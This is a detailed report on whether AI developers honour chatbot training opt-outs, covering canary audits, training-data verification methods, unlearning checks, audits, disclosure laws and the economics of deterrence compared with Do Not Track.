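Even with a known false-positive rate, the meaning of a positive result depends on how likely a violation was to begin with. If *t* is the detection rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *p* the prior probability of a violation, then

probability of a violation after a positive result = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If 50 of 1,000 developers had broken their promise, a test with a 67% detection rate and a 10% false-positive rate would flag about 34 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 950 who had kept their promise, so only about 26% of the flagged developers would have broken it.

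| Prior probability of a violation | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 27% |
| 20% | 63% | 8% |
| 5% | 26% | 2% |

Someone who starts out undecided should take a positive result seriously but shouldn't treat a negative one as proof of compliance, since it still leaves a 27% chance of a violation. For someone who thinks violations are rare, a positive result justifies further investigation but not an accusation. If the true detection rate is 33%, the bottom of the interval, the chance of a violation in the last row falls from 26% to 15%.

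Reducing false positives would help more than catching more violations. Chen and colleagues report that their detection rate stayed about the same when they lowered the false-positive rate to 1%. At that rate, the share of flagged models that were actually trained on excluded data would rise from 26% to 78%. But a 1% false-positive rate is hard to establish with only 50 compliant models, because the estimate depends on the one or two that scored highest.

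Repeating the test on a later model could also help if the developer trained it separately and treated opted-out data the same way. Positive results on both models, at the original error rates, would raise a 5% prior to about 70%. Running the test twice on the same model would add much less, because whatever caused a false alarm the first time would probably cause it again.

### A fair test of a chatbot's opt-out

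The following illustrative design uses randomly chosen canaries, as Zhang and colleagues do, and adds a second group of accounts that allow training. The second group shows whether the test could have detected anything.

1. The auditor opens 400 personal accounts and randomly chooses 200 in which to turn training off. The other 200 leave it on. The auditor saves a copy of the terms that apply that day.
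2. For each account, the auditor writes a story with one invented detail, such as the name of a village bakery, and picks that detail at random from 1,000 equally plausible ones. No two accounts share a story. An independent party holds a sealed record of the choices.
3. Both groups discuss their stories with the chatbot in similar conversations over the same weeks, and each account repeats its detail in several chats.
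4. When the developer releases a model trained after those weeks, the auditor ranks each chosen detail against its 999 alternatives by how probable the model finds it. Whoever does the ranking doesn't know which accounts had opted out.

If the model did not train on a group's chats, that group's ranks should average about 500. With 200 accounts, the average would fall below 467 by chance only about 5% of the time. Legitimate training on other people's stories should not distort the result, because it would make the unused bakery names more probable too.

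| Accounts that allowed training | Opted-out accounts | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | Not detected | The opt-out probably works, at least for most chats |
| Detected | Detected | Evidence of a breach, unless an exception or a leak explains it |
| Not detected | Not detected | The test shows nothing either way |
| Not detected | Detected | Probably chance or a mix-up, so repeat the test |

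The comparison group provides a check that the advertiser-bid experiment lacked. That experiment used an empty browser profile to show what bids looked like without tracking, but it didn't confirm that the method would catch a known misuse. Without such a group, an auditor of a chatbot could easily conclude that the developer kept its word when the test simply doesn't work.

The canaries should look like ordinary chats, or the developer's filters may discard them. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) recommends having a language model write them, so that they resemble the surrounding data but remain unique. Both groups must also chat during the same weeks because, according to *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), canaries from early in training can give very different measurements from later ones.

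The auditor must also never rate an answer, because doing so would trigger the scope exceptions. This rules out behavioural canaries in their published form, which need ratings. Text canaries don't, but they failed in Chen and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiment. If a developer uses chats only for reinforcement learning, even the accounts that allowed training would probably show no sign of it, and the test would be inconclusive.

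A partial breach would be hard to find even if the canaries worked. If a fault let in only a tenth of the opted-out chats, the average effect would be a tenth as large, and detecting it would take roughly 100 times as many canaries. Banaei and colleagues' experiment, in which 13 pairs were enough, would then need about 1,300, even with its nearly perfect reference model. The design could catch a developer that ignored the setting altogether, but it would probably miss a six-week filter failure. A provider trying to hide a breach could also weaken such tests, so a negative result is better evidence against a large accidental failure than against a deliberate breach.

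## Can developers prove that excluded data was left out?

No developer can yet prove that it left a particular person's data out of a large model. Available methods can prove narrower claims, such as which program ran on which dataset, but they can't prove that the developer used no other dataset or that nobody used a copy of the data elsewhere. Human auditors can look for such copies, but in two well-known privacy cases the outside checks were much weaker than the public had reason to think.

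### Why the finished model can't settle the question

If a model reproduces a long private chat word for word, that is enough to show the developer trained on it. The developer can show that it left a chat out only by accounting for everything it used at every stage of training. Tests of the model's outputs can't prove that a chat was left out, because a chat used in training may affect the outputs too little to detect.

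Examining the model's parameters doesn't prove that data was left out either. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that each training update depends only on the average gradient of a batch, so different batches can have the same effect.

Different chats can change a model in the same way. In a model with one parameter, gradients of 0.2 and 0.6 from two chats average 0.4, as do gradients of 0.3 and 0.5 from two others. The parameter's new value therefore doesn't reveal which pair the developer used. Matching the average gradient for every parameter is far harder in a model with billions of them. But Thudi and colleagues proved that if two datasets come from the same source, a close substitute for a batch becomes almost certain to exist as batches grow. They also found substitutes in practice by drawing many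 random batches without the record and keeping the closest match.

A training log can mislead in the same way. Suppose a developer saves the model's parameters after each training step, along with the batch used. To hide one chat, the developer could replace the few logged batches that contained it and leave the saved parameters unchanged. A verifier who repeated those steps would get almost the same parameters, and small differences are normal because computers round numbers slightly differently. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a model's owner could use such a forged log to deny having trained on a record.

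Such forgeries are easier to catch than this suggests. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the results vary when someone honestly repeats a training step. The errors in existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger than this variation, so a verifier with the full log, the data and suitable hardware could probably detect them.

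A model's parameters alone still can't prove that the developer excluded opted-out data. If two people send a chatbot the same message and only one of them has opted out, training on either copy may produce an identical model. The opt-out is a promise about the developer's conduct, so checking it requires evidence about the training process.

### Training records that a verifier can partly re-run

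*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check a developer's account of its training data without repeating the whole training run.

1. The developer computes a hash of each item of data, a short fingerprint that changes completely if the item changes at all.
2. The hashes determine the random seed, which fixes the model's initial parameters and the order of the data. Replacing one document later would produce an entirely different order, so the developer can't easily find a false dataset that fits the record.
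3. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intervals during training.
4. The verifier tests about 1% of the data. A model tends to predict a text unusually well just after training on it, so the improvement should appear at the checkpoint where the record says it should.
5. The verifier repeats any suspicious stretches of training and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

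The new checks require about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting the last step. Choi and colleagues tested them on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and on published models with up to 1 billion. The checks detected a simulated developer that had spliced two training runs together to hide the data from one of them, and another that had skipped data it claimed to have used.

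Secretly *added* data is a bigger problem, and it matters more for opt-outs. The verifier can't test whether the model remembers a text without knowing that the text exists. Repeating a stretch of training did reveal the addition, even when the extra data made up only 5% of that stretch, but the verifier has to pick the right one. The GPT-2 run had 18 stretches, so if the extra data affected only one and left no other sign, a verifier who repeated three at random would have a one in six chance of finding it.

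Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations and would miss a modest amount of data added to a few stretches of training. It would probably miss a few thousand opted-out chats for the same reason. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance. The verifier has to see the training data, so an auditor checking that one user's chats were absent would have to read everyone else's.

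### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof avoids that last problem because it lets someone prove that they ran a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. The developer could first publish a cryptographic commitment to its dataset, which fixes the contents without disclosing them. It would then prove that training on this dataset produced the model and that a given chat isn't in the dataset.

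Proving how a model was trained takes too long to be practical for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems, including Kaizen, which takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image model with 10.1 million parameters. The GPT-2 run above had 18,000 steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving that many steps would take about six months even for the image model, which is less than a tenth the size of that GPT-2.

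Liang and colleagues' own system can handle far larger models because it proves only how well a finished model predicts a given text. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the text. Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, by adding up timings for the main operations rather than timing a complete proof. The proof doesn't directly show how the model was trained, but it could help an auditor who has planted canaries, because the developer could report the probabilities the auditor needs and prove them correct while keeping the model secret.

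*zkUnlearner* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to deletion requests and adds defences against two known methods of forging batches.

Even if proofs of training took little computation, they would cover only the dataset that the developer had committed to. A proof could be mathematically valid even though the model had learned from an excluded chat. The developer might have started from an older model trained on the chat, or used "synthetic" examples written by another model trained on it. The dataset might also contain an edited copy of the chat. Even removing the user's name, as a careful developer would, changes the text's fingerprint.

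### Attestation

Attestation is cryptographic evidence, produced by hardware, of which program ran on it. In a typical arrangement, described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the program runs in a trusted execution environment, where the hardware encrypts the program's memory and blocks access by the rest of the computer, including the operating system. When the program loads, the hardware computes a fingerprint of it and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier elsewhere can check the signature and confirm that the expected program is running. Recent Nvidia chips extend this protection to GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in AI training.

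Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, added the training data to the evidence. Their system fingerprints each record as the training program reads it, then signs a combined fingerprint of the dataset along with those of the training settings and the finished model. Programs usually read records in random order, so the combined fingerprint has to come out the same in any order. Multiplication has this property:

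dataset fingerprint = *h*(record 1) × *h*(record 2) × … × *h*(record *n*)

Here *h* turns a record and its position in the dataset into a large number, and the system keeps only the remainder after dividing that number by a fixed prime. Including the position lets a checker detect whether records have been swapped.

Fingerprinting added little to training time. Training GPT-2 took just under seven hours, and fingerprinting added 0.014% when the data fitted in protected memory and 5.6% when the program read it from disk. For fine-tuning three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, it added at most 2.3%. These figures exclude the slowdown from protected mode itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that part of this slowdown, from the encrypted link between processors, is under 7% when running an 8-billion-parameter model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one, but running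 a model is less demanding than training it. On older equipment that protects only the main processor, training a large model entirely inside the protected area is often impractical, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026).

Developers spread the training of their largest models across thousands of chips, but Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of distributed training to future work. They also exclude physical attacks on the hardware, a serious omission because the developer under suspicion may own the data centre. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract attestation keys from protected Intel processors, which would let an attacker forge the evidence.

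A developer could link several hardware attestations to cover an opt-out. One would show that a filtering program had read the chat database and the list of users' settings, then written a dataset without the opted-out chats. Another would show that the model was trained on exactly that dataset. Together they would reveal whether an engineer had swapped in the unfiltered version, but not whether the list of settings was wrong or what happened to copies of the chats on other machines.

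### Chat services that keep the operator out

A developer has much less to prove if it never holds a readable copy of the conversation. Meta uses trusted execution environments this way for AI features in WhatsApp, according to its *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). When a user asks for a summary of their messages, the phone connects through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta. The phone then checks the server's attestation and compares the program's fingerprint with a third party's ledger. It sends the messages only after these checks, and encrypts them with a temporary key that Meta doesn't have.

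*The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) reports that Meta is extending the design to a chatbot mode called Incognito Chat. *Confer*, from heise online, describes a chatbot on similar principles launched by the founder of the messaging app Signal. Its encryption keys stay on the user's device. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes how such a system could protect both users' data and the model, but Claude's ordinary consumer service still relies on the account switch.

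These systems replace a promise about how data will be used with a limit on what can be collected. They seem to be the most useful technical option for ordinary users today, but they are easy to get wrong. The security company Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's system before launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several flaws that broke the system's privacy protections, which Meta has fixed. Some arose because attestation verifies only what the hardware measures, so an attacker can tamper with an input that the fingerprint doesn't cover.

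Users also have to trust the app that performs the check, and in WhatsApp's case Meta writes that app. The protection covers only the private mode, not the same person's ordinary chats. It also makes safety work harder, because an operator that can't read conversations would struggle to spot attacks spread over many requests.

### Checking a deletion after training

If a developer discovered that a faulty filter had let six weeks of opted-out chats into a fine-tuning run, it could retrain without them or use one of the methods that take less compute and adjust the existing model to "unlearn" them. If it chose unlearning, an auditor would want to know whether it had worked.

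The usual check is a membership test. If deleted records score about the same as records the model never saw, giving an AUROC near 0.5, the auditor concludes that the model has forgotten them. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tested this reasoning on models where they knew the right answer. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 records, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on only 800 of them. The second model was never fine-tuned on the other 200, so a sound test should give it an AUROC near 0.5 for those records.

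| Records | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| Books | 0.122 | 0.257 |

The test worked for the abstracts but failed badly for the books, where an auditor relying on it would have rejected a perfect deletion. Qwen scored 0.257 on the books, and a score far below 0.5 separates the deleted books from the comparison books as clearly as one far above it. The comparison books came from a different group than the deleted ones did. When Gulati and Wunder switched to unused books from the same group as the deleted ones, the Qwen score rose to 0.523. They tried this fix only on Qwen, and only after seeing the first result.

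The retrained model revealed the fault. Without one, an auditor can't tell whether a score reflects failed deletion or a poor choice of comparison. Outsiders face much the same problem with membership tests in general.

Gulati and Wunder then tried three unlearning methods that take less computation on the abstracts. To pass, a model had to give a chance-level membership score, change mainly on the deleted records, and predict other text about as well as before. None of the settings passed. Four settings of one method reached a chance-level score on average, but only by severely damaging the model, whose perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose at least twelvefold on records it was supposed to keep. They used small models and three runs per setting, so other settings or larger models might do better.

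A model can also stop producing information that it still holds. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity after unlearning. The classifier could still identify the supposedly forgotten data for all the major unlearning methods they tested.

Retraining is affordable for many fine-tuned models, and a developer that retrains can release the new version. For cheaper deletion methods, Gulati and Wunder suggest validating the audit by retraining for a representative set of cases rather than for every request. Either way, the auditor needs the developer's cooperation and a correct list of the records to delete, which won't exist if the faulty filter also failed to log which chats it let through.

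### What human auditors examine

Human auditors can ask about other copies of the data and wrong settings, which cryptography misses, but only if the audit's scope includes those questions.

Business customers often ask software companies for a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm prepares under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the company can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the company's controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether those controls worked over a period, typically several months to a year. OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise Type 2 reports.

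In a SOC 2 audit, the company describes its own system and selects the controls that the auditor tests. The report could cover a training opt-out if the company listed a control for it, such as one that removes opted-out accounts from every training export. The company doesn't have to list one, and outsiders usually can't read the full report without signing a confidentiality agreement.

Auditors also work from samples. If a fault let in chats from 1% of opted-out accounts, a random sample of 25 accounts would include an affected one only 22% of the time. The auditor would need about 300 accounts to raise this to 95%.

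In a lawsuit, the developer's opponents decide what to look for. OpenAI let experts for *The New York Times* and other publishers search its training data on dedicated virtual machines. In November 2024, after more than 150 hours of searching, the publishers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased their search results from one machine. OpenAI blamed the loss on a change that the publishers had requested. It recovered much of the material, but without the original folders and file names. Nobody showed that the loss was deliberate, but the experts were working on machines that OpenAI controlled.

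Inspection can still reveal a great deal. Evidence in a copyright case that authors brought against Anthropic showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and had kept copies even after deciding not to train on them. An auditor who looked only at the final training set would have missed those copies. But the plaintiffs were trying to show that Anthropic had their books. To prove that data was left out, a searcher would have to know about every dataset, and searchers generally learn which datasets exist from the developer.

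European data protection authorities have the strongest formal powers. Under the GDPR they can demand any information they need for an investigation and enter a company's premises to examine its equipment. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and request access to their source code. It can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, which doesn't make chatbot training opt-outs binding. Regulators may also choose not to use such powers. The UK's supervision of AI developers, for example, appears to have relied mostly on documents and explanations.

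### Two precedents: TRUSTe and Facebook

TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to show that it had reviewed their privacy practices. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recheck certified sites every year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and early 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and said it had missed fewer than 10% of the reviews due in that period.

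Even the reviews that took place may have been weak evidence that a site was trustworthy. The economist Benjamin Edelman checked TRUSTe's certifications against independent ratings of sites' behaviour and found that sites with its seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. Untrustworthy sites had more reason to buy a seal, and TRUSTe's income came from the sites it was judging.

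Under a 2012 FTC order, Facebook had to hire an independent assessor every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were operating with "sufficient effectiveness". Facebook had learned in December 2015 that the developer of a personality quiz had passed data about millions of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, but it is unclear whether Facebook told PwC.

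PwC may have tested the listed controls competently, but the order required it to assess a privacy programme that Facebook had designed, and it could rely heavily on what managers said. The data had gone to someone outside the company, where Facebook's controls were weak. An audit could similarly miss an opted-out chat if it was in a copied dataset outside the system under review.

After the affair, the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty and rewrote the rules for assessors. They must now gather their own facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely mainly on management's statements. The FTC also approves the assessor and can remove it. In 2023 the agency reported that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme. This was a more critical result than the one in 2017, though one case can't prove that the new rules made the difference.

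### What disclosure laws reveal

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the law covers models released since 2022, even those no longer in regular use. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the dates of collection, and whether the data contains personal information. The list does not include whether the developer honoured opt-outs.

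OpenAI's summary lists information from users among its broad sources, alongside public material, data from partners and synthetic data. This confirms that OpenAI trains on some users' data, as its help pages already state, but ChatGPT users can't learn from the summary whether their own chats were included.

xAI sued in December 2025 to block even this level of disclosure, arguing that the law compels speech, is too vague and forces it to give up trade secrets. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's argument, in a brief supporting the law, that the public needs to know more about how these systems are built. xAI replies that even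 a partial account of its sources could help rivals. Proving that a dataset was complete would require far more disclosure.

The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary, and the European Commission's template for it is more specific about users. Developers must say whether they trained on people's interactions with the model and whether they used data from their other products, which they must describe in general terms. They must also explain how they respect copyright holders' opt-outs. A false answer would give regulators a specific claim to challenge, but a developer that trained on chats could truthfully answer "yes" whether its filter removed every opted-out chat or failed.

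### The outside auditors due in 2026

Six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported the deadline on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also to set up internal safety teams, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

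It isn't yet clear whether these auditors will examine data use. The commitments are voluntary and centre on safety, and the standards that could define the auditors' work are due a month after the companies have to hire them. A useful audit of training opt-outs would let the auditor choose accounts at random, trace their chats into storage, and check them against the files used in each training run. The auditor would also need to search for datasets outside the approved process and publish enough of the results for users to know what the audit covered.

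## What does the web's record predict about AI developers?

The history of web opt-outs gives good reason to expect that AI developers will keep broad exceptions to their training opt-outs and will be slow to find their own mistakes. That history is weak evidence that they secretly train on opted-out chats, because most companies that ignored Do Not Track (DNT) had never promised to obey it. Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a closer precedent, since some companies that claim to honour it visibly fail to do so.

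### Four opt-outs compared

| Question | DNT | GPC | Crawler opt-outs | Chatbot opt-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did recipients promise to obey? | Very few did | Many sites that the law covers do | Large developers do for training crawlers, but often not for fetchers | Most large developers do, with exceptions |
| Is there a legal duty? | Generally no | Yes, in about a dozen US states | In the EU, under copyright law and the AI Act | Rarely a specific one, but a false promise can be illegal |
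| How many parties must comply? | Every website and tracker | Every business the law covers | Every developer, plus scrapers and dataset makers | One developer and its contractors |
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Partly, from cookies | Partly, from cookies and privacy strings | Forbidden visits, often; forbidden training, rarely | Rarely |
| What does ignoring it gain? | Income from targeted advertising | The same | Text for training and for answers | Examples of what people really ask a chatbot |
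| How precise is its meaning? | Disputed for years | State law defines it | Clear for visits, unsettled for uses | The developer defines it and can change it |

Chatbot opt-outs differ from DNT in almost every row, and some of the differences make a breach more likely to go unnoticed.

Gahnberg (2024), in *AI-Control*, compared DNT and GPC with a proposed signal for keeping web content out of AI training. The paper distinguishes coordination problems, in which everyone gains by following the same rule, from collaboration problems, in which at least one party gains by breaking it. Rules that solve coordination problems need little enforcement. For example, a computer that used its own rules instead of the Internet Protocol couldn't reach the others. Agreeing on the format of an AI opt-out is mainly a coordination problem, but getting developers to obey it is a collaboration problem. DNT's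 designers settled the format fairly easily but never secured compliance.

Gahnberg says GPC improves on DNT by leaving the signal's meaning to legislation and by putting the duty to honour it on the website the user visits, whose traffic investigators can watch. On this view, website owners start from a better position than DNT's users did because copyright law already gives them rights, although courts still dispute how those rights apply to AI training. Chatbot users benefit much less, since they accept the developer's terms before they type anything.

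Gahnberg also warns that an ambiguous signal gives companies an excuse to ignore it. Websites face this risk. Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026) reports that the IETF's work on AI preferences exposed disagreements about scope and legal grounding, and that progress on the vocabulary stalled. A chatbot's opt-out switch avoids these disputes only because one company decides what the switch means.

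### When ignoring an opt-out pays

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from their alternatives. Applied to a company that weighs only money and is indifferent to risk, this means that it honours an opt-out when

gain from ignoring it < chance of detection × loss if caught

Suppose that training on opted-out chats would be worth $10 million to a developer and that getting caught would cost it $500 million. The developer would then honour the opt-out only if the chance of detection were above 2%. At 1%, the expected loss is $5 million and cheating is profitable, but at 5% the expected loss rises to $25 million, which is more than the training is worth.

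These figures are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on the loss. The table uses the same $10 million gain, with some penalties taken from real privacy cases.

| Loss if caught | Comparable penalty | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1.35 million | Tractor Supply, over GPC and other failures | Even certainty is not enough |
| $22.5 million | Google, over Safari | Above 44% |
| $500 million | None (the example above) | Above 2% |
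| $5 billion | Facebook, after Cambridge Analytica | Above 0.2% |

When detection is very unlikely, even enormous penalties may not deter. If the chance of detection were 0.1%, the loss would have to exceed $10 billion. Becker also cites a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. If companies behave the same way, a regulator would deter them more by inspecting training data than by raising fines.

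A developer's gain from ignoring opt-outs depends on how many people opt out, because that affects how much the excluded data would add to the data it may already use. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models a company that has to remove users' data from a trained model and an auditor that checks whether it has. The damage to the company's product grows with the square of the share of data removed. If the gain from cheating followed the same rule and were $10 million when 5% of chats were off limits, it would be $1 billion at 50%. A $500 million loss would then not be a sufficient deterrent even if detection were certain. The formula comes from a theoretical limit on the damage done by removing data after training, so for chats left out before training, it suggests that the gain rises with the share of chats excluded, but not by how much.

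Defaults largely determine that share. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) checked 3.4 million websites in Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany for AI training opt-outs. On web platforms that switched the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of sites had one, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to switch it on themselves. Shoptet, a platform for online shops, appears to have introduced its default in August or September 2026. That default now accounts for 78% of the opt-outs found on Czech sites and 70% of those found on Slovak sites.

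The case of Shoptet, which opts its customers out by default, closely resembles the dispute over Internet Explorer 10. AI developers could argue, as advertisers did then, that Shoptet's customers never chose to opt out. According to Lawenda, the law has not settled whether a platform's default counts as the copyright holder's decision.

The chance of detection also varies. In Lin and colleagues' model, the less thoroughly a company deletes data, the more easily an auditor notices. Tests for training data are also more likely to detect a large breach, because it leaves more traces than a small one. A company that decided to cheat would therefore have some reason to cheat only a little. Lin and colleagues also prove that, in their model, auditors get better value from announcing how intensively they will inspect than from keeping it secret.

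### What the calculation leaves out

The largest factor this explanation leaves out is error. A company whose filter fails has not weighed gains against losses, although money still affects how much it spends on finding the fault. US Senator Ron Wyden complained to state officials that many companies undermine GPC by relying on flawed geolocation. A site that wrongly places a Californian in another state might ignore the signal without anyone deciding to break California's law.

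Harm to reputation can be counted as part of the loss, so it too depends on detection. *AIPREF update*, a technical post about the IETF's work, says the risk to an AI company's reputation seems enough to make it respect robots.txt. Competitors would also resent a company that gave websites a reason to block crawlers altogether. But the post adds that site owners have no obvious way to check whether developers respect preferences about how content is *used*. Gahnberg concludes that a violation does no harm to a company's reputation if nobody notices it.

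Employees make detection more likely, and some will quit over how a company uses data. Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* describes an OpenAI employee who resigned in protest at the company's use of copyrighted material and published an essay explaining the technical and legal objections. Secretly training on opted-out chats would be harder to defend to the engineers involved, because OpenAI openly argues that training on copyrighted material is lawful, while no developer argues that it may break its own promise.

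Losing business customers can cost a developer much more than any fine. A bank whose chatbot contract bars the developer from training on its data may leave if it learns that the developer misled ordinary users, even if the bank's own data was safe.

The calculation also treats the company as a single decision-maker, which can be badly wrong. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year and that only a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. They studied former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, whose collapse brought those companies extra scrutiny and exposed frauds that might otherwise have stayed hidden.

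A one-in-three chance of losing $500 million is an expected loss of about $167 million, far more than the $10 million gain in the example. Companies that commit fraud at such odds may have more to gain, or their managers may profit personally while shareholders bear the loss. A team under pressure to improve a model could face a similar temptation. Securities fraud differs from misusing chats, so the 10% figure can't be carried over, but it does show that a lot of misconduct can stay hidden despite legal liability.

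### The case for a similar gap

People who expect AI opt-outs to fail as DNT did can point first to the difficulty of detecting violations. Training takes place on the developer's own computers, and users cannot tell whether their chats were included. The chats are also valuable to developers because they show where the model fails real people. At a 2024 meeting on website opt-outs, participants, including staff from AI developers and publishers, saw the lack of any way to monitor compliance as a major reason for distrust (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026, *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*). *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that opt-outs will remain difficult to enforce as long as developers control how they work, and will be effective only if the law also requires transparency.

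DNT was also one of several disappointing systems for expressing privacy choices that *Privacy Preference Signals* (Hils, Woods and Böhme, 2021) compared. Websites misused P3P, and the Network Advertising Initiative's opt-out covered only four advertising companies in 2004 and 75 in early 2021. Only nine companies publicly stated their position on supporting DNT.

The exception was the Transparency and Consent Framework, which the advertising industry built itself after the EU adopted the GDPR but before the law took effect. It passes on people's answers to cookie banners, and 684 advertising companies had joined it by February 2021. Hils and colleagues argue that it succeeded because companies want a signal that gives them permission and have little use for one that takes it away. Even when people clicked "Reject all", some processing commonly continued because companies could claim a "legitimate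 interest" in it. Similarly, the AI companies that want people's data for training designed the switches that control its use, usually left them on by default and wrote the exceptions.

Web users could defend themselves with Privacy Badger, an EFF browser extension that blocks trackers unless they adopt EFF's Do Not Track policy. Chatbot users have no equivalent, because blocking a message from reaching the developer would also prevent the answer.

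The success of robots.txt with search engines does not easily carry over to AI developers. Nottingham (2024) notes in *Considerations for AI Opt-Out* that a search engine brings visitors to the sites it crawls, so both sides benefit from cooperating. Training a language model on a site brings its owner no such benefit.

### The case against

One argument that AI developers will honour their opt-outs is that they have promised to. A developer that ignored its own opt-out would be making a false statement to its users, and would face the legal risk that DNT's opponents avoided by promising nothing. It would also endanger its contracts with businesses in order to train on consumers' chats.

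The small number of leading developers is a weaker safeguard than it looks, even though regulators and reporters can watch a handful of companies more closely than thousands of websites. According to Vekaria and colleagues, 92% of web pages contain at least one outside tracker, yet a few companies have long dominated tracking by third-party cookies. DNT failed despite this concentration. The real advantage of a chatbot opt-out is that the same company makes the promise and holds the data, so it can't blame a website owner for failing to pass the signal on.

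Developers also have other data to use, and one AI company told the 2024 workshop that "there are plenty of tokens available" even if many sites opt out. Lawenda's figures support this, since between 0.70% and 3.82% of the listed sites opted out, depending on the country. These are probably underestimates, because the lists came from Common Crawl and so left out many sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of Slovak domains, which avoids this problem, the share was 4.30%.

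But popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest, and 31% of the German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular had opted out. A developer may care far more about a large newspaper's archive than about thousands of shop pages. Chats are probably more interchangeable than web pages, so a developer with hundreds of millions of users has little reason to risk a scandal by ignoring opt-outs, at least while only a minority of users opt out.

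In *Position paper for IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*, Doty, Null and Knodel are hopeful that opt-outs can work if they are standardised and come with some form of accountability. They cite *Field v. Google*, a copyright case that the court resolved partly because there were well-known ways to refuse indexing and archiving. Search engines continued to index pages. If courts treat AI training similarly, a working opt-out could help protect a developer from copyright claims, giving it a financial reason to honour the signal.

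The arguments for a gap are most convincing about what developers will openly reserve the right to do, while the arguments against one mainly give reason to doubt that developers will lie as a deliberate policy. Both can be right, so each kind of failure needs a separate prediction.

### Predictions for each kind of failure

| Failure | Prediction for the leading developers | What would count against it |
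|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Rare for training on chats, common for fetching pages | A leading developer withdraws its training opt-out, or most fetchers start obeying robots.txt without legal pressure |
| Narrow scope | Exceptions survive, and new uses of data often start outside the opt-out | Several developers drop the exception for rated chats without a regulator asking |
| Changed terms | At least one developer weakens its promise by the end of 2028 | None does, even if many more people opt out |
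| Error | The most common kind of breach, and often slow to come to light | Thorough audits of several developers trace random accounts into training files and find no opted-out chats |
| Secret breach | Uncommon as company policy, and more likely small than large | Documents or testimony show that managers at two or more developers knowingly trained on opted-out chats |

The safest prediction is that AI developers' opt-outs will be narrow, because the exceptions already exist and do developers little harm as long as help pages disclose them. Developers are unlikely to openly refuse to exclude chats from training, because competitors offer an opt-out and withdrawing one would attract more attention than quietly adding an exception.

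Microsoft is due to start honouring the shared training signal for websites in February 2027, which will be an early test. Long, unexplained delays would suggest that open refusal is more likely than the table indicates. So would a decision to ignore opt-outs that a platform had set by default, as the advertising industry did with Internet Explorer 10.

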